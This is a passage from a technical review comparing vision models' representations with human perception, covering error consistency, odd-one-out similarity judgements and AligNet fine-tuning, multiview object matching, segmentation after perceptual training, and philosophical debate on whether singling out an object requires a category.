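The SigLIP and supervised transformers are about equally accurate on ImageNet, at 75.0 and 76.4 percent, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. Rearranging the pieces creates new patterns where they meet, and a model might recognise the animal from these patterns alone. The BagNets provide a check on this shortcut because they can detect such local patterns, and they scored close to chance.

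People saw all 144 pictures for 750 milliseconds each and chose from nine icons. The best of the 86 models approached the human score, which Doshi and colleagues call an approximate baseline. They don't give the number of participants in their description of the experiment.

Another experiment restricted attention in DINOv2, one layer at a time. The score dropped sharply when patches in a middle layer could attend only to neighbours within one or two patches, but barely changed when they could attend only to patches farther away. The supervised transformer depended less on distant patches. These results support the idea that DINOv2 recognises the animals by relating distant parts to each other.

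The comparison between training objectives is less reliable. The pictures look like paintings, and models trained on huge collections of captioned web images have probably seen many more paintings than a model trained on ImageNet. The readouts also differed, since SigLIP matched images to written category names while DINOv2 used a trained classifier.

### Partly hidden objects

*Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 people and 24 models on the same ImageNet photographs, covered with randomly placed circles that left between 7 and 100 percent of the image visible. Each person completed 896 trials online. In each trial, they saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories.

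Several models, particularly those trained with text, were more accurate than people on the covered images. To see whether models and people found the same categories difficult, Tousi and colleagues correlated their accuracies across the 16 categories. More accurate models generally had higher correlations with people, but none agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. The gap was larger for the kinds of mistakes they made. Two vision-language models reached about half the agreement found between people, and most others were lower. Like people, the vision-language models tended to confuse related things, such as trucks and cars. Many models trained without text answered "clock" or "bottle" too often, perhaps because the circles resemble parts of those objects.

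Tousi and colleagues suggest that language helps models infer the hidden parts. But a model trained on more than 100 million images without text also outperformed people, so the amount of data may explain some of the advantage. The circles also scatter small gaps over the whole picture, unlike a cup that hides part of a saucer, and a model can often name the object from what remains visible without completing its outline.

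### Measuring whether errors coincide

Comparing accuracy by category can hide differences between individual images. Geirhos and colleagues introduced *error consistency* to measure whether two observers, human or artificial, get the same images wrong. The formula is

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp),

where *c*_obs is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. The expected share, *c*_exp, is what two observers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ would reach if their errors were unrelated:

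*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

A κ of 1 means that the two always succeed and fail on the same images, a κ of 0 means that their errors coincide as often as chance would predict, and a negative κ means that they coincide less often than that.

Suppose a person recognises 70 of 100 silhouettes and two models each recognise 80. The agreement with the person expected by chance is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 for both models. Suppose also that 18 of model A's 20 errors are on silhouettes the person also missed, but only 6 of model B's are.

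| | Both right | Both wrong | Only the person right | Only the model right | *c*_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 68 | 18 | 2 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 56 | 6 | 14 | 24 | 0.62 | 0 |

The models are equally accurate, but only model A tends to fail on the same silhouettes as the person. This doesn't prove that they use the same method, since a silhouette might be hard for the model and the person for different reasons.

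Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, agreement beyond chance (κ) between networks and people was close to 0. The networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other.

Error consistency also has statistical limits. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a 95 percent confidence interval for κ can be about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. Klein and colleagues also show that κ still depends on accuracy after the correction for chance. A model that recognised 95 of the 100 silhouettes could agree with the person above on at most 75 of them. They would be expected to agree on 68 by chance, so κ couldn't exceed 0.22. Klein and colleagues recommend images hard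 enough that people get about half of them right.

### Forty-five models on four tasks

In August 2026, Athreya and Malladi used published human data to test 45 models. Fifteen were image encoders, such as DINOv2 and CLIP. The other 30 answered in words, and 23 of those were closed commercial models.

In the first task, models chose among 16 names for each of 80 filled black silhouettes. Ten people had done this for the earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues. In the second, models saw 120 sets of three coloured marks and picked the mark in each set whose colour was least like the others. The human answers were based on judgements from 20 online workers. In the third, models counted the colours in 40 scatterplots. This task had no human responses to individual images, only a published estimate that people can handle about 6 to 12 colours. In the fourth, models picked the odd one out from photographs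 of objects.

On silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the average person. Thirty of those had a κ below the human ceiling of 0.489, the average κ between pairs of the ten people. The table shows some of the results.

| Observer | Accuracy | κ with the ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
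| DINOv2 | 80.0% | 0.441 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Supervised transformer | 76.2% | 0.218 |
| MAE | 38.8% | 0.188 |

GPT-5.5 and the supervised transformer were equally accurate but made different errors. Their κ values differed by 0.29, which corresponds to a difference of about 11 percentage points in agreement with people. Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was only 0.38.

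A model with a κ below the ceiling can still be within the human range, because people also differ from one another. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine, κ ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 31 agreed with the group at least as well as its least typical member did. The count of 30 models below the ceiling is also sensitive to noise, because four of them scored between 0.470 and 0.482, and a few different answers on the 80 images could have moved them above it. The gap between the best models and the supervised transformer is better supported than that exact count.

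The models' rankings on the four tasks agreed only weakly, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.62. BEiT, which learns to predict hidden patches, was the best of all 45 models at counting colours (92.5 percent) and the worst at silhouettes (36.2 percent). DINOv2 led the encoders on colour similarity, matching the human choice 70 percent of the time, but was only average among all the models on the object photographs. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on silhouettes but matched the human colour choice only 31 percent of the time, less than the 35 percent a model would get by always choosing the same position.

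Some of this inconsistency may come from the readouts. For silhouettes and counting, the encoders had readouts fitted to other examples of the task, while the models that answered in words had only a prompt. The tasks also test different abilities, and only some involve the grouping that divides a scene into objects. Picking the odd colour out of three marks and choosing among three photographs both require comparing separate items, so neither task shows whether a model would group a blue handle with a white mug. Athreya and Malladi use silhouettes to test closure, but a filled silhouette has no gaps in its outline to complete, so the task is better described as recognition from overall shape.

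### Training objectives and scale across the tests

| Test | Higher scores | Lower scores | Effect of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline fragments | models with the most training data | most other models | large for data, smaller for computation |
| Scrambled layouts | MAE, CLIP | supervised models, DINOv2 | larger models not consistently better |
| Visual anagrams | SigLIP, DINOv2 | supervised models, BagNets | hard to separate from the objective |
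| Covered photographs | vision-language models | models with less data and no text | more data seemed to help |
| Errors on silhouettes | several commercial models; CLIP and DINOv2 among encoders | MAE, BEiT | no consistent benefit |

Models trained with text do well in every test that includes them as a separate group, but they have usually seen far more images too. MAE's results vary most. It is among the best at detecting scrambled layouts and among the worst at recognizing silhouettes, probably because only the silhouette task requires sorting images into categories. MAE learns to fill in missing patches, which doesn't require it to give different pictures of a dog similar embeddings. The silhouette test assigned each image to the category with the nearest average embedding, and earlier work found that MAE's patch embeddings are poorly suited to such comparisons.

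DINOv2 ranks differently in the two tests for a different reason. In the test with scrambled layouts, its middle layers did well and its last few did worse, but the main score used only the last layer. The anagram test used a trained classifier, which could recover information that a direct comparison of embeddings would miss.

With natural photographs, the two-dot study by Adeli and colleagues ranked the later DINO models first, MAE next and supervised models last. Supervised models also ranked last on the scrambled layouts, but MAE ranked ahead of DINOv2. The two tests use different parts of the model's output, since the two-dot readouts received the embeddings of two patches while the layout test compared whole images. Photographs also provide several cues at once, so a model that follows interrupted outlines poorly can still group a mug's patches by colour and position. Such a model may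 do well on photographs and badly on fragments.

The evidence on scale is more consistent than it first seems. In the fragment test, the amount of training data mattered much more than computation per image. Lonnqvist and colleagues cite a similar pattern for odd-one-out judgements of photographs, where training data and training objective affected agreement with people but model size did not.

The findings on distance are harder to reconcile. Singal found that the signal that two patches in a photograph belong to the same object weakens as they get farther apart, yet DINOv2 needs attention between distant patches to solve the anagrams. DINOv2 may use distant patches to identify the whole animal without storing in each pair of patch embeddings that both belong to it. Running Singal's probes on the anagrams could test this, because the same two pieces can be neighbours in the wolf and far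 apart in the elephant.

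## Similarity judgements and training models to match them

People might judge a red mug to be similar to a saucer because they use both for tea, or to a red apple because of its colour. Several research groups have compared such judgements with the similarities between a model's embeddings of whole images, and some have trained models to match the judgements. Matching people's judgements of what a mug resembles is different from matching their judgements of where it ends, though training a model to do one might help it do the other.

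### Choosing the odd one out

Many of these studies use THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Each kind has an everyday name and is easy to identify as the central object of its picture. In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three of the photographs and picks the one least like the other two. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. Each choice implies that the person finds the remaining two objects more alike than either is to the one picked, without anyone having to rate the similarity with a number. The psychologist Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million such choices from 5,301 online workers.

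In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) determined which of three images was a model's odd one out. They took one embedding for each whole image, calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, and counted the image outside the most similar pair as the model's choice.

Suppose each of a model's embeddings has only two numbers, the first high for tableware and the second high for red things. A red mug's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), a white saucer's is (1, 0) and a red apple's is (0, 1). These vectors all have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product.

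| Pair | Similarity | Image left over |
|---|---|---|
| Mug and saucer | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 | apple |
| Mug and apple | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | saucer |
| Saucer and apple | 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 | mug |

The mug and the apple are the closest pair, so the model picks the saucer as the odd one out. If a person picked the apple, the model gets this triplet wrong.

The model's score is the share of human choices it matches, and guessing would match a third. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 choices for each of 1,000 triplets and estimated the noise ceiling at 67.2 percent.

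### Better classifiers were not better matches

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately models classify photographs and how well they agree with people about similarity. Across a wide range of models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099. The task's format doesn't explain this, because the more accurate classifiers did much better when the researchers took the correct answers from category labels instead of from people.

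Larger ImageNet models classified images better but didn't consistently agree more with people's similarity judgements. Changing the architecture had little effect on agreement, while changing the training objective of a single architecture had a substantial effect. Models trained on captioned images, or on labelled collections larger and more varied than ImageNet, agreed with people more. But among the captioned-image models, the better classifiers agreed less.

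The researchers then tested whether the embeddings contained the right information with the wrong emphasis. They left each network frozen and learned a matrix *W* that multiplies its embeddings. With *s*ᵢⱼ for the dot product of the transformed embeddings of images *i* and *j*, the probability that *a* and *b* are the closest pair is

*p*(*a*, *b*) = exp(*s*ₐᵦ) / (sum of exp(*s*) over the three pairs).

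Training adjusts *W* to make the human choices as probable as possible, with a penalty for large weights. In the example, the original similarities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 give the apple a 36 percent probability of being the odd one out. If *W* doubles the tableware number, the mug becomes (1.2, 0.8) and the saucer (2, 0). The dot products become 2.4, 0.8 and 0, which raises the apple's probability to 77 percent.

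A matrix with hundreds of rows and columns could memorise the training triplets, so the researchers tested it on objects it had not been fitted to. Agreement with people still rose substantially. It also rose on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover from the embeddings, but sports-related and royal objects were not, especially in models trained on ImageNet alone.

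### Training on a teacher's judgements

A learned matrix can only re-weight what a frozen network already computes. Changing the network itself requires far more judgements, on more varied images, than people have provided. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues generated these judgements with a model in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; journal version 2025). Their method is called AligNet.

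The researchers began with a large SigLIP model as the teacher and learned a transformation of its embeddings from a larger set of THINGS responses (4.7 million, from 12,340 people). They trained the transformation to match the probability that people would pick each object in a triplet as the odd one out, rather than individual choices. If people would split 60 to 40 between two objects, the teacher should assign them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. Few triplets had enough responses to show such a split, so the researchers estimated the probabilities with a statistical model fitted to all the responses. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, against a ceiling of 66.7 percent.

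They next ran the teacher on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and used its embeddings to group the images into clusters of related things. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. They labelled each triplet with the teacher's three probabilities, so no person judged these triplets.

Finally, they fine-tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce the labels. For a triplet with teacher probabilities *p*ₖ and student probabilities *q*ₖ, the quantity to minimise is

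*L* = Σₖ *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ) + *λ* |*θ* − *θ*₀|²,

where *θ* stands for the student's weights, *θ*₀ for their values before fine-tuning, and *λ* sets how strongly the penalty holds them there. The sum is 0 when student and teacher agree exactly. If the teacher gives the apple, saucer and mug 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07, and the student gives them 0.36, 0.44 and 0.20, it is about 0.35. Like the experiment in which Adeli and colleagues copied DINOv3's Gram matrix, this transfers similarities from one network to another. But the similarities are between whole images, and none of them concerns two patches of one image.

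To test the students, the researchers collected a new dataset, Levels, from 473 people. It has three kinds of triplet:

- coarse-grained, with three images from different categories
- fine-grained, with three images from the same category
- class-boundary, with two images from one category and one from another

Five people judged each triplet, and the correct answer was the one most of them chose. The table gives the percentage of matching choices before and after fine-tuning.

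| Model | THINGS | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer, base | 34.9 → 60.5 | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| Supervised transformer, large | 34.8 → 60.8 | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| DINO | 46.8 → 60.6 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 → 62.1 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
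| SigLIP, base | 43.2 → 62.5 | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| Human reference | 66.7 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

The supervised models started close to chance on coarse-grained triplets, but were excellent at telling when one image came from a different category. A classifier has to separate dogs from fish, but its training does not directly reward it for placing dogs nearer to fish than to chairs. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that newer vision models also agree less with people on coarse-grained similarity than on fine visual detail.

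Several scores in the table exceed the human reference. For Levels, the reference is how often one person's choice matches the majority of the others. As with average IoU, a model can exceed it just by giving the most common answer. A model that always did so would score 100 percent, so a score of 68.6 percent leaves considerable room for improvement.

Some of the gain came from the teacher model itself. In a control, the students learned from the same teacher without its fit to the human judgements in THINGS. This raised the base supervised transformer's score on coarse-grained triplets from 36.1 to 56.2 percent, about 20 of the 32 points it gained from the full method. The teacher, SigLIP, had learned from captions, which may already reflect much of how people sort things. But the control lowered DINOv2's score from 57.4 to 49.4 percent, so its gain from the full method came from the human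 data.

The networks also differed in how much they had to change. A learned transformation of frozen embeddings reached 68.2 percent on coarse-grained triplets for the base SigLIP model, almost as much as full fine-tuning, but only 41.0 percent for the supervised transformer.

Fine-tuning also made the models more likely to be uncertain about the same triplets as people. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by how close its three similarities were to one another, and a person's by response time. On coarse-grained triplets, the correlation between the two was at most 0.18 before fine-tuning and 0.48 to 0.51 afterwards, even though the models were not trained on response times.

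The fine-tuned models did better on other tasks too. When they learned new categories from one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, it improved by up to 9.5 percentage points. These are all classification tasks, in which the model labels what an image shows, and the paper's main results include no test of segmentation.

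### When other images change the answer

AligNet gives each image one fixed embedding, so its similarity score for a mug and an apple never changes. People's judgements shift with what else they are looking at. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two images show vehicles. People shown a picture of a deer as context picked the canoe, leaving the two images that contain animals.

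Born and colleagues let the context image *c* change how much each direction in the embedding counts. The similarity of images *i* and *j* becomes

*s*ᵢⱼ = **x**ᵢ · (*A*_c **x**ⱼ),

where a small trained network computes the matrix *A*_c from the embedding of the context image. In the earlier example, a teapot as context might multiply the tableware number by 4 and leave redness alone. The similarities are then 2.4 for mug and saucer and 0.8 for mug and apple, so the apple is the odd one out. A tomato might multiply redness by 4 instead. That gives 0.6 and 3.2, and the saucer is the odd one out.

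Taking context into account improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15 percent. It helped all three kinds of network tested, both in their original form and after AligNet fine-tuning.

However, the way Born and colleagues built the test probably favours context. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each response into six triplets, each containing the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones, with the rejected picture as the odd one out. The right answer is therefore the picture that people found least similar to the central one, which serves as the context. A simple rule that picks the picture least like the context might do well, but the main comparison doesn't include such a rule.

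### Recognising one object from different viewpoints

A THINGS triplet contains three different kinds of object, so it can't test whether a model recognises a particular mug from another angle. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this, called MOCHI. Each trial has two images of one object from different viewpoints and one image of another object, often of the same kind, and the task is to find the odd one out. The benchmark has over 2,000 sets of images, which include chairs, cars and invented shapes without names, and 35,000 trials from over 500 people.

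The researchers rescaled accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 percent is perfect. People scored 78 percent, which on a test with three options would mean about 85 percent correct. The best model, the largest DINOv2, scored 44 percent. A DINOv2 model with about a thirteenth as many parameters scored 32 percent, so scale helped, but even the largest model was far below people. CLIP models averaged 29 percent, and MAE models scored at chance. The researchers used the CLS token for MAE, so its score may be a poor measure of its patch embeddings.

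Two years later, a model trained in a different way matched human performance. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested VGGT, a transformer that receives several images of one scene and learns to predict the depth of each pixel and the position of each camera. It also predicts its confidence in each depth estimate. To choose the odd one out, the researchers gave VGGT the images in pairs and averaged this confidence over the pixels. Two views of one object should fit together and produce high confidence, so they picked the image whose pairs had the lowest confidence.

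On the 2026 study's selection of trials, VGGT scored 83.0 percent and people 78.9, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. DINOv2-Large scored 28.5, even though VGGT uses that network to encode its images. The comparison isn't quite even, because VGGT processed both images of a pair together, while the researchers compared DINOv2's embeddings of separate images by cosine similarity. In the 2024 study, models performed significantly better with a trained classifier than with such direct comparisons.

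VGGT's confidence also predicted which trials people found hard. The researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by how clearly its confidence separated the matching pair from the others. People were right 63.0 percent of the time in the least clear group and 92.5 percent in the clearest, and the correlation between clarity and human accuracy across the groups was 0.83. Averaging within groups removes much of the noise, so the correlation for single trials would be lower.

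VGGT reached this agreement without learning from any human judgements, and its training objective isn't defined in terms of objects. But each image in the task presents only one object. Picking out that object is harder in some images, such as one of a chair floating over a mountain range, because the model has to ignore an unrelated background. Even then, an observer could recognise the chair in both views without being able to say exactly where its legs end.

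### From similar categories to the same objects

The odd-one-out task hardly tests whether a model with human-like similarity judgements also picks out the same objects as people. Most of its images have one central object, which the photographer has in effect already selected. A model that treated a mug and the patch of table under it as a single unit could still embed the photograph close to one of a saucer and far from one of an apple. It would then give the same answers as a model that separated the mug from the table.

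AligNet changed some similarities that may have depended on the background. Before fine-tuning, a supervised transformer placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute to shared texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it placed lizards near other animals. The network could have learned to separate the lizard from the leaves around it, or it could equally have learned that pictures with that mixture of textures belong with animals.

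Networks can match human similarity judgements after learning very few distinctions. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes small networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 2 to 64 broad classes. These networks matched the similarities derived from THINGS better than any other network in the comparison. Sorting photographs into a few broad classes does little to train a network to find the edge of a mug or tell one mug from two.

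There is, however, slight evidence of a link. Before fine-tuning, DINOv2 agreed with people most on THINGS, followed by DINO and then the supervised transformer, and the same three kinds of model ranked in the same order on the two-dot reaction times. But two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six.

Training on similarity could even make it harder to tell objects of the same category apart. AligNet tends to move the embeddings of same-category images closer together. If patch embeddings change in the same way, patches on two different mugs would become more similar. Sabri and colleagues had already found that similarity between patch embeddings barely distinguishes individual objects of the same category.

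Another approach uses human data about which parts of an image matter. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), Fel and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify images while also relying on the features that people had marked as important. This is closer to object selection, because it rewards a network for using the same parts of the image as people. But the parts that identify an object may not cover all of it. Someone might recognise a mug by its handle, and a network that relied on the handle would match that person even if it didn't represent the rest of the mug as part of the same object.

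Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how well vision models segment images after training on similarity judgements. They used NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. Each triplet has a reference image and two variations, and people chose the variation more like the reference. The images in a triplet show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or the number of objects. The set keeps only triplets on which everyone agreed.

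Fine-tuning moved the preferred variation closer to the reference until its distance was at least 0.05 smaller than the other variation's. The judgements apply to whole images, so to make training affect the patch embeddings too, Sundaram and colleagues averaged them all and joined the average to the CLS token. They then froze each network and trained a linear layer to turn its patch embeddings into masks. The table gives the mean IoU between these masks and the datasets' masks.

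| Dataset | DINO, before → after | DINOv2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 0.729 → 0.745 | 0.686 → 0.635 |
| ADE20K | 0.342 → 0.391 | 0.441 → 0.418 |
| Cityscapes | 0.562 → 0.573 | 0.535 → 0.528 |
| COCO | 0.810 → 0.816 | 0.759 → 0.761 |
| DAVIS 2017 | 0.809 → 0.818 | 0.794 → 0.810 |

DINO improved on all five datasets, but by a large margin only on ADE20K. DINOv2 got worse on three. Sundaram and colleagues point out that DINOv2's original training had drawn on those three, so any further training on different images might have hurt its performance on them. They report improvements in 16 of 20 comparisons, counting both IoU and the share of correctly labelled pixels.

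The results depended on the kind of judgement. The researchers repeated the training with the same number of triplets from THINGS, from a set of distorted image patches and from ImageNet categories. Training on NIGHTS gave the best segmentation, and many of the other versions did worse than the original DINO. THINGS triplets made the models worse overall at counting and at finding another photograph of the same item of clothing. Judgements about which kinds of thing are alike, the sort that AligNet starts from, are therefore not an obvious way to improve masks.

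Counting requires some separation of individual objects. When the researchers estimated the number of objects in an image from the images most similar to it, training on NIGHTS reduced the error in 35 of 36 comparisons. But when they trained a linear classifier to predict the number from the embeddings, on one of the same datasets, accuracy fell for five of the six models. The training seems to have made the similarity between images depend more on the number of objects, without adding information about that number to the embeddings. NIGHTS contains many triplets that differ in the number of objects, which would explain the stronger dependence.

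Even the segmentation gains are only indirect evidence that the models pick out the same objects as people. The reference masks come from dataset annotators, and this kind of segmentation labels regions by category without separating instances of the same category. The average over patches is also the same however the patches are grouped, so training gives no direct signal about which patches belong together.

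No published study seems to have tested whether training on similarity judgements makes a model divide scenes more as people do. Much of the material for such a test exists. The AligNet models are public, as are the original versions to compare them with, and Adeli and colleagues have collected reaction times for 1,020 pairs of dots. If the fine-tuned models predicted those times better than the originals did, similarity training would have improved more than the models' categories. Testing pairs of patches on two objects of the same kind, such as the two mugs, would show whether the training had also made the models worse at telling individual objects apart.

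## What human judgements can fix in a learned representation

Similarity judgements mostly concern what kind of thing an image shows, while masks and pairs of dots concern where one thing ends and another begins. These two questions would be hard to separate if people had to think of a mug as a mug to single it out. A model that lacked people's categories then couldn't select objects the way people do. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether singling out an object requires categorising it.

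### Does selecting an object require a category?

Pointing at something doesn't fully determine what one is pointing at. Someone who points at a mug also points at its front surface and its clay. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears the unfamiliar word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and more pointing won't help, because anyone who points at one of these points at the others too. Quine's example concerns the meaning of words, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sortals*, he also proposed that people can divide the world into objects only once they have language and the concepts of identity and quantity.

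A *sortal* is a concept such as "mug" or "dog" that determines what counts as one thing of that kind and, on many accounts, whether something is the same one at a later time. The philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out that the same stack can be one deck or 52 cards, so "how many?" has no answer until someone says what to count. Xu (1997), in *From Lot's Wife to a Pillar of Salt*, attributes to the philosopher David Wiggins the view that people can pick out individuals only under some sortal. Newstead, in *Singling Out Objects without Sortals*, reads Wiggins as making the weaker claim that there must be a kind that settles whether two things are identical, but the person thinking about them doesn't have to know what that kind is.

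Goodman (2012), in *Why and How Not to Be a Sortalist about Thought*, explains the reasoning with a bronze statue. Melting it would destroy the statue but not the piece of bronze, so the two seem to be different objects in the same place. They would also have the same mask. If so, thinking about one and not the other takes more than a location, and the sortalist concludes that it takes a concept of the right kind. Goodman replies that this argument depends on a disputed claim about what objects are. But choosing between a whole and its parts is a problem on any view, because anyone who points at a mug's handle is also pointing at the mug.

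The best argument against sortalism about thought is that people can be wrong about what something is, or have no idea. A person who wonders whether "this" is a mug must already have picked it out. Newstead imagines a museum visitor who holds a small woven cylinder with a lid and admires how intricate it is. The visitor doesn't know that it is a Japanese eel trap, but he surely knows which object he is admiring. Newstead concedes that the visitor still thinks of it as some sort of basket, so the example shows only that people can pick out an object without the correct specific category. It doesn't show that they can do so without any category.

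In *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, Pylyshyn (2001) proposed that the visual system picks out objects without categorising them, using four or five *visual indexes*. Each index works like the word "this". It stays with its object as the object moves or changes colour, without encoding any of the object's properties. Pylyshyn argued that vision needs a mechanism like this even to register that six dots lie on a line, because it has to specify which six things form the line, whatever their colours and shapes.

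The main evidence for indexes comes from *multiple-object tracking*. In this task, a person sees several identical shapes, a few of which flash. All the shapes then move around, and the person has to say which ones flashed (the targets). A description such as "the black disc" fits every shape equally well, so it can't be used to pick out the targets. According to Peters and Kriegeskorte, people can follow perhaps three or four targets, and up to eight if they move slowly enough. A sortalist could answer that "disc" still determines what each index is attached to, even if it doesn't distinguish one disc from another. The experiments are better evidence that people can track individuals without using differences in category than that they can select them without using any category.

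The philosopher John Campbell held that conscious attention to an object lets a person know what "that" refers to, before any sortal comes in. *Reference, perception, and attention* agrees that reference comes before sortals but denies that it depends on attention to whole objects, because such attention brings top-down knowledge into vision and would therefore involve sortals. Raftopoulos and Müller (2006), in *Nonconceptual Demonstrative Reference*, instead locate reference in an earlier step, when visual segmentation finds a separate, persisting object and opens an object file for it. The two-dot experiments by Korjoukov and colleagues give some support to the claim that attention to whole objects draws on knowledge, since people were slower to link the parts of a pictured animal when the picture was upside down.

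### The duck and the car

Both sides cite research on infants. In a task that Fei Xu and Susan Carey introduced in 1996, an experimenter brings a toy duck out from behind a screen and puts it back, then does the same with a toy car. The infant never sees both at once. The experimenter then removes the screen to reveal either one toy or two. Infants who have worked out that there are two toys should look longer when they see only one. Twelve-month-olds did, but ten-month-olds generally didn't, unless they had first seen both toys at the same time.

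According to Wagner and Carey (2003), nine-month-olds can succeed if the experimenter names the toys differently ("Look, a duck", "Look, a car"). They fail if the experimenter calls both "a toy", or if each toy comes with its own sound instead of a word. This fits the view that names help infants count things they would otherwise treat as one.

The failures fit the opposing view, because infants who don't yet use the difference between a duck and a car can still follow an object by its location and movement. Carey (1994) concluded in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world* that even young infants have one very general sortal, *physical object*, but perhaps none as specific as "cup" or "bottle" before about 11 months. Xu and Carey use "physical object" to mean a Spelke object. Newstead describes a later experiment by Xu, Carey and Welch in which ten-month-olds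 saw a toy duck standing on a toy truck, treated the pair as one thing and expected it to move together. Older children were surprised if the duck and truck didn't separate when someone lifted them.

Whether "physical object" is a category is partly a question of terminology. Xu counts it as a sortal because infants use it to determine what to count and when an object persists. The philosopher Michael Ayers agrees that people use the concept this way but denies that it is a sortal, because it doesn't specify what an object essentially is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics think the infants may have no such concept and may only be tracking things perceptually. There seems to be good evidence that people can select a mug without the category "mug". But they need some way to choose between the mug and its handle, and Goodman suggests that principles built into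 perception can provide this without a concept.

A model could share people's segments without sharing their categories. It might outline a white mug, a blue mug and a white saucer exactly as people do, but group the white mug with the saucer rather than with the blue mug. Conversely, a model could label every mug pixel correctly while representing nothing that distinguishes the two mugs.

### What same-or-different judgements fix

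Suppose a person judges, for every pair of patches in an image, whether the two belong together, and never contradicts themselves. If they group patch 1 with patch 2, and patch 2 with patch 3, they also group patch 1 with patch 3, a property called transitivity. These judgements define a *partition*, which puts every patch into exactly one group.

Four patches form six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers about which pairs belong to the same object, but only 15 of them are consistent enough to define a partition. Consistency also makes most answers redundant. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, but if someone sees only two objects in it, comparing one patch with each of the other 195 determines all the remaining answers.

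To compare a representation with the partition, a researcher needs a measure of similarity between embeddings, such as the dot product. The representation satisfies the judgements if some threshold *t* separates the two kinds of pair:

*s*(*i*, *j*) > *t* for every pair judged "same", and *s*(*i*, *j*) < *t* for every pair judged "different".

This is possible exactly when the least similar "same" pair is more similar than the most similar "different" pair.

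Here are two invented models of the two mugs, with one patch on each body and one on each handle. Every vector has length 1. The person counts each mug and its handle as one object.

| Patch | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Left mug, body | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) |
| Left mug, handle | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) |
| Right mug, body | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Right mug, handle | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6) |

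The dot products are as follows.

| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body and handle of one mug | same | 1 | 0.64 |
| Both bodies | different | 0 | 0.36 |
| Both handles | different | 0 | 0.36 |
| Body of one mug, handle of the other | different | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives all six correct answers for both models, although the models represent the mugs differently. In model B, the third number is high for bodies and the fourth for handles, so a probe could easily tell them apart. In model A, the body and handle of a mug have identical embeddings, so no probe could distinguish them. The judgements can't reveal this difference because nobody asked the person about parts.

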